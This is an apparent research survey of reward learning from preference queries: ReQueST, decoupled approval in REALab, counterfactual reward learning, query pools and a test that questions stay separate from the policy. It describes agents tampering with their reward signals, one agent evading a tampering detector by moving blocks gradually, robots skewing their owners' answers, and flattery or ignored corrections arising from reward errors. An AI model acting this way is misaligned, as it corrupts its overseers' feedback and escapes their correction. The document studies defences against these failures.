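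However, the policies can behave badly throughout the learning phase, because they ignore everything the system has learned about the reward. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but an owner wouldn't want it at home. In the main experiment, the system learned to balance a pole on a cart while a program answered the questions. The experiment used only versions centered on the estimate, which performed about as well as training on the true reward. Selecting informative pairs greatly reduced the number of questions, but one simple task is weak evidence of how much the loop would matter in a household.

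### Asking about behavior that never happened

ReQueST, the system mentioned earlier that generates questions about imagined behavior, avoids dangerous exploration. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced the system, whose name stands for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". It first uses recorded behavior to learn a generative model of the likely starting states and the effects of each action. In the basic design, the recordings come from random policies, so the agent that will later optimize the learned reward has no influence on them.

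The system then composes trajectories from scratch, and a user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Four reward models train on the labels. Reddy and colleagues use four acquisition functions, and each produces its own trajectory:

- The first maximizes disagreement among the reward models.
- The second maximizes predicted reward, to find behavior that the models overrate.
- The third minimizes predicted reward, to collect examples of unsafe states, which are rare in ordinary behavior.
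- The fourth maximizes the distance from trajectories that the user has already labeled.

An optimizer free to compose anything could produce nonsense that no user can judge. For each acquisition function $J$, the system therefore looks for the trajectory $\tau$ that maximizes

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's probability under the generative model and $\lambda$, unrelated to the $\lambda$ in REGIME, sets how much realism counts. The table shows how $\lambda$ could change the question for a household robot.

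| Imagined clip | Disagreement | $\log p$ | Score, $\lambda = 0$ | Score, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Score, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bucket floats through the air | 0.9 | -20 | 0.9 | -1.1 | -19.1 |
| The robot carries a full bucket | 0.5 | -2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | -1.5 |
| The robot mops | 0.1 | -1 | 0.1 | 0 | -0.9 |

Without a penalty, the question is about the floating bucket. With a moderate penalty it is about the full bucket, and with a heavy penalty it is about mopping, which the reward models already evaluate fairly well. The best penalty in the experiments varied by task. Training a simulated racing car worked best when the trajectories had to follow the generative model exactly, while a navigation task needed no penalty.

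#### Results with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two systems whose questions could only cover real behavior in a training environment. One showed the user a reward-maximizing policy's behavior, and the other showed random behavior. ReQueST's final performance was at least twice as good. In the navigation task, its reward model classified all unsafe states as unsafe, and its agent never entered one. The other systems' reward models classified none of the unsafe states as unsafe, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

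The navigation task strongly favored ReQueST. The agent started in one corner during training and in the opposite corner during the test, near a trap it had rarely approached before. ReQueST could generate questions about any position on the map because the researchers wrote the rules of movement into the system and set the realism penalty to zero. The result shows that questions about unvisited places can be very valuable, but it leaves open whether a model trained on random behavior could have generated them.

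When the researchers tested the reward models in the training environment, ReQueST did no better than the other systems, and sometimes did worse. Real trajectories are more useful if the agent will keep working in the conditions that produced them. The racing game gives better evidence for synthesis, because ReQueST had to learn its generative model in that game, and the training and test conditions were the same. ReQueST still did better than the other two systems, mainly because they asked repetitive questions and had few examples of the car leaving the road.

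The second acquisition function partly replaces the evidence a policy would have provided. Early in the navigation task, the reward models had been trained on demonstrations that led up and to the right toward the goal, so they predicted even higher reward beyond it. The system generated positions in the far corner, and the simulated user labeled them neutral. A policy trained on the same reward would have gone to that corner and stayed there.

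#### A test with human contractors

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with human contractors in a more complex setting, a three-dimensional arena where the agent must eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version, the agent can fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena, with instructions to avoid the edge, and a simulator learned from their recordings. Contractors spent another 10 hours giving feedback on clips generated by the simulator, drawing a curve for each clip to show how good every moment was. The first 500 clips came from random actions in the simulator, and the next 200 maximized or minimized the predicted reward.

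The finished agent ate two of the three apples on average. A standard reinforcement-learning agent with access to the true reward ate all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning, even in the best case. ReQueST's training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them mistakes by contractors. Removing the recordings that contained falls did not significantly change the finished agent's safety.

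In another version of the task, the distance between two blocks determined the standard agent's reward. The agent learned to push the blocks apart, which kept its reward high until the end of the episode, and it barely ate any apples. ReQueST avoided most of this tampering because contractors gave low scores to imagined clips in which the agent came close to a block. Questions from a separate source can therefore teach an agent not to tamper with its reward before it has had a chance to try. But Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that this works only for tampering that people recognize.

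Random clips also produced few questions about success, since only about 10 of the first 500 showed the agent eating an apple. When contractors labeled moments as good, unsafe or neutral instead of drawing curves, the reward model had only those few examples of success, and the agent struggled to eat even one apple. The curves worked because they also rewarded getting closer to an apple. The finished agent still needed a programmed bonus for eating apples, because otherwise it could have earned the most reward by standing next to one.

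These results show that the method is feasible with human feedback. Rahtz and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the policy's own behavior for comparison, so the results don't show whether imagined clips are better than clips of the policy.

#### Retraining the simulator on the agent's experience

A simulator trained on random or human behavior may be too inaccurate for complicated tasks. Reddy and colleagues suggest gradually training it on the agent's experience. This would make the simulator more accurate in the states the agent visits, but it would also let the agent's behavior influence the candidate pool again.

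The agent's habits would then affect which imagined clips look realistic, as in the earlier bucket example. Suppose the household robot stops carrying full buckets, and newer recordings gradually replace the old ones in the simulator's training data. The simulator may become worse at predicting how full buckets move, and the log-probability it assigns to a realistic clip may drop from -2 to -12. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the clip's score then falls from 0.3 to -0.7, and the system asks about mopping.

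The fourth acquisition function has an additional weakness because it measures the distance between trajectories with the generative model's encoder, so retraining the encoder can change which behavior counts as new. Engineers could avoid both effects by using one simulator that keeps learning from the agent for planning and a frozen one for questions. But the frozen simulator would stay inaccurate in places that only the agent has reached.

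### Why the reward is weakest where the policy ends up

The clearest evidence that a separate pool has a drawback comes from an experiment in which Christiano and colleagues asked all the questions at the start of training. A program with access to the true reward answered them, and the total number of answers stayed the same, at 700 for the simulated robots and 5,500 for the Atari games. Only the timing of the questions and the behavior shown in the clips changed. Performance was poor, and the policies sometimes behaved bizarrely.

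In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept the ball in play in endless identical volleys. A plausible explanation is that a beginner loses many points and scores few, so the early clips gave the reward model information mostly about losing. Once the agent never missed the ball, it had nothing more to gain from the learned reward. Comparisons between clips of those volleys and clips of points scored would have trained the reward model to value scoring, but the questions had already ended.

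Christiano and colleagues attribute the failure to the change in the states that the policy visits. Let $d^\pi(\sigma)$ be how often the policy produces clip $\sigma$, and $\mu(\sigma)$ how often the clip appears in the pool. The reward model's average error on the policy's behavior is at most

$$C \times (\text{its average error on the pool}), \qquad C = \max_\sigma \frac{d^\pi(\sigma)}{\mu(\sigma)}$$

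Suppose one kind of behavior makes up half of what the policy does but only 0.1% of the pool. Then $C$ is at least 500. An error of 10 on that behavior adds 5 to the average error on what the policy does but only 0.01 to the average error on the pool, so a test on the pool would hardly detect it.

The policy also tends to find such errors, because it selects behaviors with high predicted reward. Suppose the robot can choose among 100 behaviors that all have a true reward of 0, and the learned reward for each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The policy picks the behavior with the highest learned reward, which is about 2.5 too high on average.

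If the owner then gives the correct values of ten behaviors chosen at random, the policy's choice is still overrated by about 2.5. But if each of the ten answers is about the behavior the policy currently prefers, the ten largest errors disappear, and the next choice is overrated by only about 1.2. Questions about the policy's own behavior therefore remove the errors that most affect its choices, even though the policy never tries to help the learner.

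Early questions may still have produced poor results because their pool was bad, rather than because it was separate from the policy being trained. Untrained policies cover very little of a game, while REGIME's exploration is designed to cover everything its features can describe. The frozen reward models of Ibarz and colleagues are harder to explain this way. They came from the most successful runs and were trained on the full schedule of 6,800 labels, spread over the whole training of another agent, so they should have been able to identify good play.

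New agents trained on these frozen models did no better than ordinary agents in any of the nine games, and much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the three games in which they exploited the reward model. The first agent's clips evidently didn't cover the mistakes in the reward model that a different agent would discover. Ibarz and colleagues compare the corrections people make during an ordinary run to adversarial training, in which a system learns from examples an opponent designed to fool it.

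### Fixed pools for language models

Developers of language models often use comparisons that don't depend on the policy being trained. Zhan and colleagues cite InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, for which most of the human labeling didn't depend on later training steps. They say the same of PEBBLE, although its standard implementation draws questions from recent behavior throughout training. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the responses also come from other language models rather than from the policy.

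Drawing responses from a separate pool of models solves the problem of the chatbot that refuses 99% of medical questions. If some of those models answer the questions, people can compare an answer with a refusal, and the chatbot can't prevent this by refusing more often. But the pool may contain few examples of the mistakes that the chatbot learns later.

Such a mistake can spread quickly under the training goal introduced with direct preference optimization. The best policy under that goal multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by $e^{r/\tau}$ and then rescales, where $r$ is the learned reward and $\tau$ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference. Suppose a flattering kind of response has a probability of 0.01% under the reference, and the reward model overrates it by 0.5 compared with otherwise equal responses. With $\tau = 0.1$, its probability rises by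 a factor of almost 150, to about 1.5%.

A pool of 10,000 responses from the reference model would contain about one flattering response, and people might never see it. A pool of the same size from the trained policy would contain about 146. With $\tau = 1$, flattering responses would be only 1.6 times as common under the trained policy as under the reference model, so the old pool would still represent the new policy fairly well. Developers who want to keep a fixed pool can limit how far the policy moves, but this also limits how much it can improve.

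The example treats the flattering responses in isolation. A real reward model generalizes from similar responses, so it might correct the error without seeing any flattering responses, or it might spread the error to other kinds of response. None of the experiments in this section used a language model, so they don't show how much worse a chatbot would do with a fixed pool than with one that follows the policy.

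### Mixing the two sources

A mixed pool could combine the advantages of both sources. Suppose a share $\rho$ of the pool comes from a fixed source with distribution $\nu$ and the rest comes from the current policy:

$$\mu(\sigma) = \rho\,\nu(\sigma) + (1-\rho)\,d^\pi(\sigma)$$

The factor $C$ can then never exceed $1/(1-\rho)$. If a fifth of the pool is fixed, the average error on the policy's behavior is at most 1.25 times the average error on the pool, however far the policy has moved. A clip that makes up 5% of the fixed source will also make up at least 1% of the pool, whatever the policy does.

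Mixing the candidates doesn't guarantee that people will see both kinds, though. Suppose the system shows the owner the 10 pairs with the highest disagreement from a pool of 100. If the fixed source supplies a garden pair that scores 0.3, and the policy's behavior supplies 10 pairs that each score 0.4, the owner won't see the garden pair. To prevent this, engineers would have to reserve a share of the questions for each source and apply the acquisition function to each source's pairs separately. If they reserved a fifth of 700 questions for the fixed source, the owner would answer 140 questions about behavior that the policy can't control.

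Reserved questions also need whole pairs from the fixed source, because random pairs of individual clips would very rarely compare two garden clips.

The evidence on mixing is indirect. Ibarz and colleagues combined human demonstrations with questions about the agent's behavior, and the demonstrations helped greatly in four of nine games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents without demonstrations made no progress. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,100 labels outperformed one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A single recorded episode often improved performance significantly.

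But in most of those runs people never compared clips of the demonstrations. The agent learned to imitate the human player, which changed the states that appeared in its own clips. Demonstrations can thus widen the pool of possible questions even if all the questions are about the policy, as long as the policy keeps visiting the states the human showed it. Demonstrations can also mislead the agent, and they did harm in Enduro, where the human player was relatively weak.

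In a more direct but less encouraging test, Hu and colleagues' method did worse when it drew some of its questions from the whole store of past behavior. But those questions used random clips from old policies, which may have included little worth asking about, and the scores measured only how well the policy did its task.

A mixed pool doesn't fix a reward model that can't represent the owner's preferences. In the earlier example with one weight for speed, the owner liked fast movement in the kitchen and slow movement in the garden. Suppose half of the questions come from a fixed source, split evenly between the two places. By choosing where to spend its time, the robot can set the kitchen's share of all questions between 25% and 75%. The best-fitting weight then ranges from about -1.1 to 1.1, so the robot can still decide whether the learned reward favors fast or slow movement.

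## Isolating the beliefs and testing the separation

A robot with no control over the candidate pool can still influence which questions its owner is asked. If it runs the vacuum cleaner while its owner compares clips from a simulator, the noise changes the answers, which update the posterior used to choose the next questions. The policy can also reorder the questions through an encoder it shares with the query model. Researchers have designed protections for the answers and the encoder, but most of these don't protect the pool.

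### Taking one action and asking about another

An answer about an action is safest if it arrives before the robot acts. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a scheme in which the agent sends a person a description of each action it proposes and waits for a score. The person has therefore judged the action before it can interfere with the scoring. But the agent would have to wait for a person at every step.

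Their own method, decoupled approval, gets a similar benefit without the wait. The person scores a single action instead of comparing two clips. The score should already reflect the action's long-term consequences, so the agent maximizes only its next score. In a state $s$, one step of training works like this:

1. The agent draws two actions from its policy $\pi_\theta$, independently of each other. It takes the first, $a$, and asks the person about the second, $k$.
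2. The action $a$ leads to a new state $s'$. The person's true approval of $k$ is $\delta(s,k)$, but the agent receives a score $\tilde d$, which $a$ may have altered.
3. The agent updates the policy's weights with a step of size $\alpha$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \tilde d\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

A high score makes $k$ more probable, whatever $a$ was. An ordinary approval-based agent uses the same update with $k = a$, so an action that raises its own score becomes more probable.

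The guarantee covers interference that adds some amount $c_{s'}$ to the score, where the amount depends on the new state but not on the question. The average update is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

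The last term splits into two factors because $c_{s'}$ depends on $a$, the gradient depends on $k$, and the agent draws the two independently. Its second factor is zero:

$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The average update is therefore the same as it would be without any interference.

For example, let the owner's true approval be 1 for dusting and 0 for vacuuming, and let the vacuum's noise add 3 to any score. A robot that gets scores for the actions it takes receives 3 for vacuuming and 1 for dusting, so it learns to vacuum. A decoupled robot that vacuums half the time receives an average of 1.5 for questions about vacuuming and 2.5 for questions about dusting. The average for dusting is 1 higher however often the robot vacuums.

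Comparisons between clips already remove an offset like this, since adding 3 to both clips leaves the difference unchanged. Decoupling matters more for answers about a single action or claim, such as the question about the kitchen shelves. On that question, the vacuum shrinks the gap in approval between a wanted change and an unwanted one from 1 to 0.4. This effect isn't a constant offset, because noise can't add to the approval of an owner who would have said "yes" anyway. The wanted change still scores higher, so the average update is weaker but still in the right direction.

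#### Results when the agent can move its own feedback

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a platform for experiments on this problem and suggests that it could serve as a unit test for tampering incentives. The platform's simulated worlds store feedback in physical objects that the agent can push. In the decoupled approval experiments, the distance between two blocks represented the score, as in one of Rahtz and colleagues' tasks.

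The agent's job was to collect small apples worth 1 each, then stand on a sensor to unlock a door and eat a large apple worth 10, which ended the episode. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the score the agent received ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
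| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from maximizing only the next score. Approval agents threw the blocks around when they passed them on the way to the apples, but didn't seek them out. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. The policy-gradient version tampered no more often than an agent that gained nothing from moving the blocks and presumably moved them only by bumping into them.

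The detector is a useful contrast. It had caught every tampering episode of an agent it hadn't trained on, but the agent that trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Each result averages only two training runs. Tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs, except for ordinary reinforcement learning, so the reductions from decoupling look real. The policy-gradient agent's gain in return, from 13.4 to 13.7, could be due to chance. All the approval scores came from a network trained on the true reward. Most agents trained for about 100 million steps, far more than people could supervise one by one.

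#### What decoupling leaves open

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about interference is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise scores only on questions about those same actions. If the vacuum's noise adds 3 to questions about vacuuming and nothing to questions about dusting, a robot that vacuums with probability $p$ gets an average score of $3p$ for vacuuming and 1 for dusting. The update favors dusting while $p$ is below one third. Above that it favors vacuuming, and vacuuming more often raises its average score further. This fits their suggestion that some protection may remain as long as the policy rarely chooses such actions. They believe the assumption also fails in REALab, where the method worked anyway.

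The method is also harder for the person, who has to judge an action the robot didn't take and imagine what would have happened if it had.

Decoupled approval doesn't protect the choice of questions, because the action taken and the action asked about come from the same policy. If the robot would throw out old food in one of every thousand draws, 700 questions will include an average of 0.7 about throwing out food. The policy's behavior also determines the state in which the system asks. Uesato and colleagues present this as an advantage because it concentrates feedback on situations the agent reaches. Hu and colleagues favor recent clips for much the same reason, with the same drawback that the agent's behavior influences the choice of questions.

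The Q-learning version is slightly better in this respect, because it gives every action at least a small chance of being asked about. It also needs a correction for asking about some actions more often than others. Without it, tampering rose from 12% to 19% of episodes. So how often the system asks about each action can affect what it learns, even if the person scores every action honestly and the two draws are independent.

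Nothing in the cancellation proof requires the policy to supply the question. The system could draw $k$ from a fixed distribution $\nu$ and multiply the update by $\pi_\theta(k \mid s)/\nu(k \mid s)$. The average is then

$$\sum_k \nu(k \mid s)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(k \mid s)}{\nu(k \mid s)}\,\big(\delta(s,k) + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

where $\nu$ cancels and leaves the same expression as before, provided that $\nu$ gives some probability to every action the policy might take. The price is noisier training. If the robot mops 90% of the time and $\nu$ asks about mopping only 10% of the time, each answer about mopping counts ninefold. The owner would hear about throwing out food as often as $\nu$ dictates, but only in the rooms that the robot visits.

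### Treating answers as evidence about a fixed reward

Decoupling changes which behavior the training reinforces. Everitt and colleagues describe a different kind of protection, which changes what the agent is trying to maximize. In direct reward learning, the agent maximizes the reward that the user intends, $\theta^*$, instead of whatever reward function the system has currently learned. The user's answers $D$ serve only as evidence about it:

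$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(s_t;\, \theta^*) \;\Big|\; D,\, \pi\Big], \qquad P(\theta^* \mid D) \propto P(D \mid \theta^*)\,P(\theta^*)$$

No action can change $\theta^*$, so this process is uninfluenceable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent then has only one possible reason to influence the answers, which is to make them more informative about $\theta^*$. Their result needs three assumptions:

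- The answers affect the world only through the agent's own actions.
- The intended reward gives no information about how the world responds to actions.
- The reward doesn't depend on the answers themselves.

A system that chooses questions can violate the first assumption because earlier answers determine the next question, and asking that question can bring the owner into the kitchen, where they may drop crumbs. An agent that seeks informative answers can also cause harm. Everitt and colleagues mention one that forcefully interrogates its user.

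The answer model $P(D \mid \theta^*)$ is a more serious difficulty. Nobody observes $\theta^*$, so the agent can't check which answers people give for each intended reward, and the designers have to supply the model. If they assume that people never make mistakes, a robot that plans with their model expects a value of 5 from the question about the shelves, whether the vacuum is on or off. It has no reason to seek or avoid the noise, so even a small bonus for a clean floor will keep the vacuum running. If engineers instead train a policy by trial and error on the learner's beliefs, the policy can still learn that noise increases its reward, as in the original example.

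Designers who trust people too little create the opposite problem. If the robot assumes an error rate of 45%, an owner's "no" lowers its belief that the owner wants the shelves rearranged only from 0.5 to 0.45. Rearranging then has an expected value of 0.45 × 10 - 0.55 × 8 = 0.1, so the robot rearranges the shelves right after the owner told it not to. Everitt and colleagues list this as a drawback of the approach. An agent won't learn from a correction it judges uninformative. Ignoring a correction is sensible if it is a mistake, but the agent can tell mistaken corrections from valid ones only as well as its answer model allows.

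### The reward that the system would have learned

Counterfactual reward learning avoids the need to specify the answer model. Armstrong and colleagues introduce it with the example of a message in an envelope. If the agent's goal is the reward that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, the agent can't influence it. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the message itself. But if the goal is what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on, writing a message is pointless, because the message isn't evidence of what would have been there.

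To apply this to any learning process $\rho$, designers choose a fixed policy $\pi_{\text{safe}}$. For each possible environment $\mu$, they define the correct reward as the one that $\rho$ would have learned if $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ had been acting there:

$$P(R \mid \eta, \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_{\text{safe}}, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho)$$

The sum is over complete histories $h$ and doesn't involve the agent's real policy. The comparison agent in the grid world with the two parents worked this way, and its safe policy was to walk straight to the mother.

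For the shelves, the safe policy could be to wait in the charging dock with the vacuum off whenever a question comes up. The robot then maximizes the reward that the owner's answer in a quiet room would have produced. If the owner says "yes" beside the vacuum, the probability that they would have said "yes" in a quiet room is only 0.625. Asking beside the vacuum is therefore worth 2.6 to the robot, while asking in quiet is worth 5, so the robot turns the vacuum off.

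A learner with a correct answer model gets the same numbers, but the robot needs different knowledge to reach them. It has to predict how the same owner would have answered in quiet, and never has to relate answers to a hidden $\theta^*$. Everitt and colleagues argue that an agent can learn to make this prediction from experience if the same process produces the answers in both situations. In practice, someone must have heard enough answers with and without the noise to know that 60% of unwilling owners give in to it. The method also keeps every flaw of $\rho$ that doesn't depend on the agent's behavior, so if owners misjudge a clip in a quiet room, the counterfactual reward contains the same error.

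Ignored corrections are a problem here as well, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may ignore an update that wouldn't have happened under the safe policy. Suppose a robot breaks a vase and its owner tells it never to touch vases again. Under the safe policy, the robot would have been sitting in its dock, so the owner would never have mentioned vases. The correction therefore isn't part of the reward that the robot maximizes.

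They suggest letting people replace the learning process itself and designing the agent to plan as if no replacement were coming, so that it has no reason to resist one. This would let the owner switch the robot back to following its current reward function. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify at run time is almost certainly riggable. The more room the owner has to correct the robot along the way, the more the robot can gain by influencing the owner. An uninfluenceable process requires designers to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent.

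### What counterfactual questions would require

Counterfactual learning protects the reward while the robot's actual behavior still determines which questions come up. A counterfactual version of the selection rule would ask the question that the rule would have chosen under the safe policy:

$$\tilde q_t = \arg\max_{q \in \tilde C_t}\; a(q;\ \widetilde{\text{posterior}}_t,\ \widetilde{\text{encoder}}_t)$$

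A tilde marks the value a quantity would have had if the safe policy had acted from the start. To compute these values, the system needs the clips the safe policy would have produced, the answers the owner would have given about them, and an encoder trained only on those clips and answers.

The difficulty grows with each round, because every answer affects the next question. Twenty yes/no questions have 1,048,576 possible sequences of answers. A system could sample a few likely sequences, but it would need a model to predict the answers. That model would have learned from questions that the real policy led to, so the policy's influence would return through the training data.

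Actually running the safe policy would be much simpler. A second robot could follow it, or the same robot could follow it for an hour each day, and people could judge those clips where they can't hear the vacuum. The system would then have to imagine only the owner's state of mind, because living with the first robot may still change the owner's answers. This amounts to drawing questions from a separate source and having people answer them in a quiet room.

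It also reveals a conflict in the choice of the safe policy. Waiting in the dock is a good policy for getting honest answers but a terrible one for generating questions, because every clip shows a robot in a dock. Designers would therefore have to choose two policies, one that explores to generate the pool and one that stays out of the way to get honest answers. Even then, the pool would lack the mistakes that the real policy discovers, as any separate pool does.

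### Keeping the policy out of the encoder

Policy training can change the features the learner uses to compute its uncertainty. The most common way to prevent this is to give the policy and the reward model separate networks. This takes more memory, and the reward model loses any useful features that policy training might have given it.

A cheaper option keeps one encoder for both and blocks the policy's gradient before it reaches the shared weights. The policy head still reads the features, but only the reward loss updates them:

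$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\lambda\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{reward}}(\theta, v)$$

Here $\theta$ is the encoder's weights, $v$ is the reward head's weights, $\lambda$ is the coefficient on the reward loss, and $\eta$ is the step size. The policy must then use features suited to reward prediction, which may leave out information needed to move around.

The choice of which gradient to block matters. An engineer who worries that the small set of answers will distort the policy's features might block the gradient from the reward loss instead. The policy loss alone would then shape the encoder, so every uncertainty estimate would rest on features that training selected for earning reward.

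With separate networks or a correctly stopped gradient, the policy loss can't shrink the noise feature as it did in the earlier example with speed and noise. But the policy can still shrink it indirectly through the clips it produces. Many engineers use weight decay, which shrinks all of a network's weights slightly at each training step unless training on the data offsets it. If the robot never produces clips that differ in noise, the reward loss won't offset the decay of the noise feature. At a decay of 0.01% per step, a feature that depends on a single layer of weights would shrink tenfold in about 23,000 steps.

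Freezing the encoder also prevents this. The features then do not change after pretraining, so the learner can never distinguish two responses that the pretrained network represents identically.

#### A frozen encoder in practice

*ActiveUltraFeedback* combines a frozen encoder with a pool that doesn't come from the policy. The encoder is a pretrained reward model with 4 billion parameters. An ensemble of small reward heads makes predictions from the encoder's features, and the standard deviation of those predictions is the uncertainty. For each batch of 64 prompts, the system chooses one pair of responses per prompt, then retrains only the heads.

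Even with fixed features, the heads' disagreement can be misleading. If one head gives two responses rewards of 0 and 1 and another gives them 5 and 6, the heads agree completely about the comparison, but each response's reward has a standard deviation of 2.5 across the heads. Comparisons can't correct this, because they depend only on differences in reward. Training therefore includes a penalty that pulls the predicted rewards toward an average of zero. A second penalty keeps each head close to its own random starting weights, so that the heads don't all converge on the same answer while data are scarce. Its effect fades as more data come in.

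The candidates come from 30 language models. One of them also gives the answers by scoring each response for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. Fine-tuning starts only after the data set is complete, so the policy can't affect the pool, the answers or the encoder during a run.

The results depended heavily on the selection rule. The starting model averaged 0.506 on four benchmarks. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen pairs raised the average to 0.552. A rule designed to pair a high-reward response with a low-reward one raised it to 0.633. A rule that picks the most uncertain pair, the one most similar to the disagreement rules in robotics, raised it to only 0.522. For training a separate reward model, the most uncertain pairs did better than random pairs, but the difference was within the range that the researchers attribute to chance.

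A separated system can therefore produce good training data. The best active rules matched or beat standard data sets with as little as a sixth of the comparisons. But none of the experiments used an encoder that kept learning or a pool of the policy's own responses, so they don't measure how much the separation reduces performance.

### What remains shared

Systems with separate weights often share an origin. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Qwen 3 235B judges the responses and also writes some of them, and the frozen encoder builds on another Qwen 3 model. The policy is an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tulu 3 series, and two larger models from that series contribute to the pool.

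Such overlap can produce shared blind spots. If the judge, the encoder and the response writers all learned from text with the same factual error, none of them will flag it. The policy didn't cause this blind spot, because pretraining ended before the policy's training began, but it can still benefit from it.

The system also used the same prompts to collect comparisons and to fine-tune the policy, so a topic missing from those prompts was missing from both the comparisons and the fine-tuning.

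Developers, however, do carry information from the policy back to the questions, because they look at how the trained policies perform and then change the system. *ActiveUltraFeedback* tuned several settings of the query model separately for fine-tuning and reward modeling, based on what worked best for each. Its choice of judge is an even clearer example. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored 0.839 on RewardBench 2, which tests how well a model recognizes better responses, while the judge it eventually used scored 0.744. It chose the lower-scoring judge because, in early experiments, policies trained on the Skywork model's answers got much worse.

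The performance of earlier policies thus determined which model answered the questions in later runs. This was good engineering, since it caught a problem that the benchmark had missed. Closing this path would therefore have a drawback. If the researchers had refused to look at any policy's results, they would have had good reason to keep the Skywork model.

A choice among 16 settings passes on at most 4 bits of information about how the policies performed, but it can determine the answers to all of the about 60,000 comparisons in a full data set. The danger depends on how developers measure performance. If they rank policies by the learned reward, their choices favor whatever made that reward easy to earn, just like the developers in the earlier example who kept copying the highest-scoring robots. Benchmarks with independently checked answers are much safer.

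### A test for full separation

The questions are fully separate from the policy if a causal diagram of the whole system, including the people who run it, has no directed path from the policy's parameters to any question. Paths from the questions to the policy are harmless and necessary, because the questions have to affect the learned reward that trains the policy.

Without a directed path from the policy to the questions, as Everitt and colleagues note of such diagrams, the questions can't causally depend on the policy. This gives a way to test for separation. Let $\theta$ now stand for the policy's parameters, and $U$ for everything that affects the questions but that the policy can't affect, including all the random seeds. Each question is then some function $q_t = f_t(\theta, U)$, and full separation implies

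$$f_t(\theta, U) = f_t(\theta', U) \quad \text{for all } \theta,\ \theta' \text{ and } U$$

An engineer can therefore swap the policy, keep everything else the same, and see whether the questions change:

1. Give each part of the system its own random seed. If the policy and the selection step take numbers from one shared generator, a policy that uses an extra number changes every later draw.
2. Run the system with one policy, and record every question and the posterior after every answer.
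3. Put in a different policy, restore all the seeds, and run the system again. Training must not overwrite either policy during the test.
4. Compare the questions round by round, and then the posteriors.

This test follows directly from the definition. A limited literature search found no published version of it for preference questions. REALab is the closest work, but it measures whether an agent tampers with its feedback, not whether the agent's policy changes the questions.

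The posteriors matter because two policies can lead to the same questions but different beliefs. The system asks about the shelves both when the vacuum is on and when it is off, but over many households the average belief in A ends at 0.5 with a quiet policy and 0.8 with a noisy one.

The difference between the policies appears only when the engineer compares the same household under both, so comparing averages isn't enough either. If owners beside the vacuum answer at random, the average belief is 0.5 under both policies. But an owner who wants the shelves rearranged always leaves the learner certain of A when asked in quiet, and only half the time when asked beside the vacuum.

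#### Running the test with noise and with people

Identical seeds don't always give identical results, because large computations on several processors can round numbers in a different order each time. *ActiveUltraFeedback* reports that when the same reward model was trained five times with one seed, its RewardBench 2 score had a standard deviation of 0.004, compared with 0.011 for five different seeds. Tiny differences can also change which of two questions with nearly equal scores is chosen. An engineer should therefore first run the test several times with the same policy, to see how much the questions vary when the policy doesn't change.

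With that baseline, the comparison becomes statistical. A convenient measure is the total variation distance between the question distributions under the two policies:

$$D(\theta, \theta') = \frac{1}{2}\sum_q \big|P(q \mid \theta) - P(q \mid \theta')\big|$$

The total variation distance between the two policies' question distributions is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. If 90% of questions are about the kitchen under one policy and 60% under the other, and the rest are about the garden, the distance is at least 0.3. Small differences take many runs to detect. An engineer needs about 700 independent questions per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of garden questions from 10% to 15%. Questions from a single run aren't independent, because each one depends on the earlier answers.

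People are the hardest part to repeat. An owner who has answered a question remembers it and can't be reset to an earlier state. A simulated owner can be, but it tests only the kinds of influence that its programmer thought of. The alternative is to assign real households to the two policies at random and compare the groups. This includes whatever effects the policies have on people, but it gives up the comparison within a single household and needs far more data.

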